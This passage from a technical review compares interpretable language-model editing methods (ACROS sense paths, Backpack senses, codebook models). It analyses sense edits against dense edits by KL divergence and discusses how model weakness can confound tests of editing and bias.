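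Quality is almost unchanged, and the same recipe also preserved perplexity in Pythia-410M and OPT-350M. However, the sense path adds 131 million parameters to the original 362 million, and training it took about 130 GPU-hours. Processing a text takes 3% to 6% longer on a GPU. Generation could slow down more, because the current code doesn't reuse earlier computations as ordinary models do.

The method produces a weak interface. After training, g was −0.05, and the sense path contributed only about 1.7% as much as the original hidden vector. When Cruz and Aji applied the method to a version of SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters, g was even closer to zero, and strengthening the best sense had about half as much effect on predictions. They suspect that the senses can improve a better model less, so training does little to open the gate. An objective that directly rewards the use of senses might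 solve this, but they have not tried one.

ACROS also can't remove a behaviour the way a Backpack can. Turning down a gendered sense of "nurse" in a Backpack removes what that sense adds to the prediction. In ACROS, removing every sense only restores the original model, including its bias. To balance the pronouns, an editor would have to train the senses to offset the bias in the frozen path's predictions. Sense finetuning may be able to do this, because changes to the senses still affect the logits linearly, but the original association would remain in the model.

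### Are sense edits cleaner than dense edits?

Cruz and Aji compared sense edits with dense edits on word substitutes. They kept each change to the dense hidden vector no longer than the sense change, and used the human answers to choose the best sense for the sense edits and the best coordinate for the dense edits.

| Edit | Average rise in log-probability of the substitutes | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
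| Best sense | 0.00164 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Best dense coordinate | 0.01024 | 177 × 10⁻⁷ |

The dense edit had 6.2 times the effect at 31 times the KL divergence, which is less than the square of 6.2. To see why the square is the right yardstick, suppose an edit adds εv_w to the logit of each word w, where ε sets its strength. If the change is small, then approximately

effect = ε × (average of v over the substitutes − average of v over all words)

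KL = (ε² / 2) × variance of v

with the averages and the variance weighted by the model's probabilities. Halving ε therefore halves the effect but divides the KL by four.

Scaling down every dense edit by a factor of 6.24 would match its average effect to the sense edit's and reduce its KL by a factor of 6.24², or about 39, from 177 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁷. That is about 20% lower than the sense edit's 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. The one case that Cruz and Aji present in detail, for the word "charge", follows the same pattern. The dense edit had 7.1 times the effect and 45 times the KL, which is slightly less than the square of 7.1, about 50.

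This calculation assumes the edits are small enough for the two approximations to hold. The assumption is reasonable here, because even the dense edit changed the substitutes' probability by only about 1% on average. It would not hold for an edit strong enough to change which word the model outputs.

These averages don't show which kind of edit is cleaner in general. The dense search covered 960 coordinates, each in two directions, while the sense search covered 32 senses, and having more candidates makes it easier to find a good edit. A direct test would adjust the strength of each edit until both had the same effect, then compare their KL.

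### Editing a weaker model

A model can look easier to edit because it is weaker, not because of its architecture. Suppose a strong model completes the Space Needle prompt with "Seattle" 60% of the time and "Paris" 1% of the time, while a weaker model does so 10% and 1% of the time. To make the two cities equally likely, an edit has to shift the log-ratio of their probabilities by ln 60, or 4.1, in the strong model and by ln 10, or 2.3, in the weaker one. The smaller edit will probably cause less damage elsewhere.

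Locality tests can favour weaker models too. If a test only checks whether answers to other questions stay the same, a wrong answer passes as long as it doesn't change. Before any edit, the converted Backpacks completed at most 12.5% of the test facts correctly, so there were few correct answers that an edit could damage.

A weaker model may also have learned fewer of the stereotypes in its training text. At each of the three sizes that Skianis and colleagues tested, the differential Backpack predicted text better than the original and had more gender bias before editing. Bias doesn't depend only on quality, since their 350-million-parameter models were less biased than their 170-million-parameter ones. Lower quality can also put the weaker model at a disadvantage, because a model can draw correct conclusions from an edited fact only if it knows the other facts involved.

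Comparing an editable model with two dense models, one of the same size and one of the same quality, would reduce these problems. Suitable models already exist. The 70-million-parameter differential Backpack has a dense counterpart of equal size and another, the eight-layer transformer, of nearly equal perplexity. For the codebook model with eight codes per head, the dense counterpart of equal size has 410 million parameters, and the one of nearly equal perplexity has 160 million. If the football codes steered better than a well-tuned steering vector in both dense models, neither size nor quality would be likely to explain the difference.

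Models with equal perplexity can still differ in what they have learned, as the BLiMP scores show. A test of factual edits should therefore use facts that all the models get right before editing.
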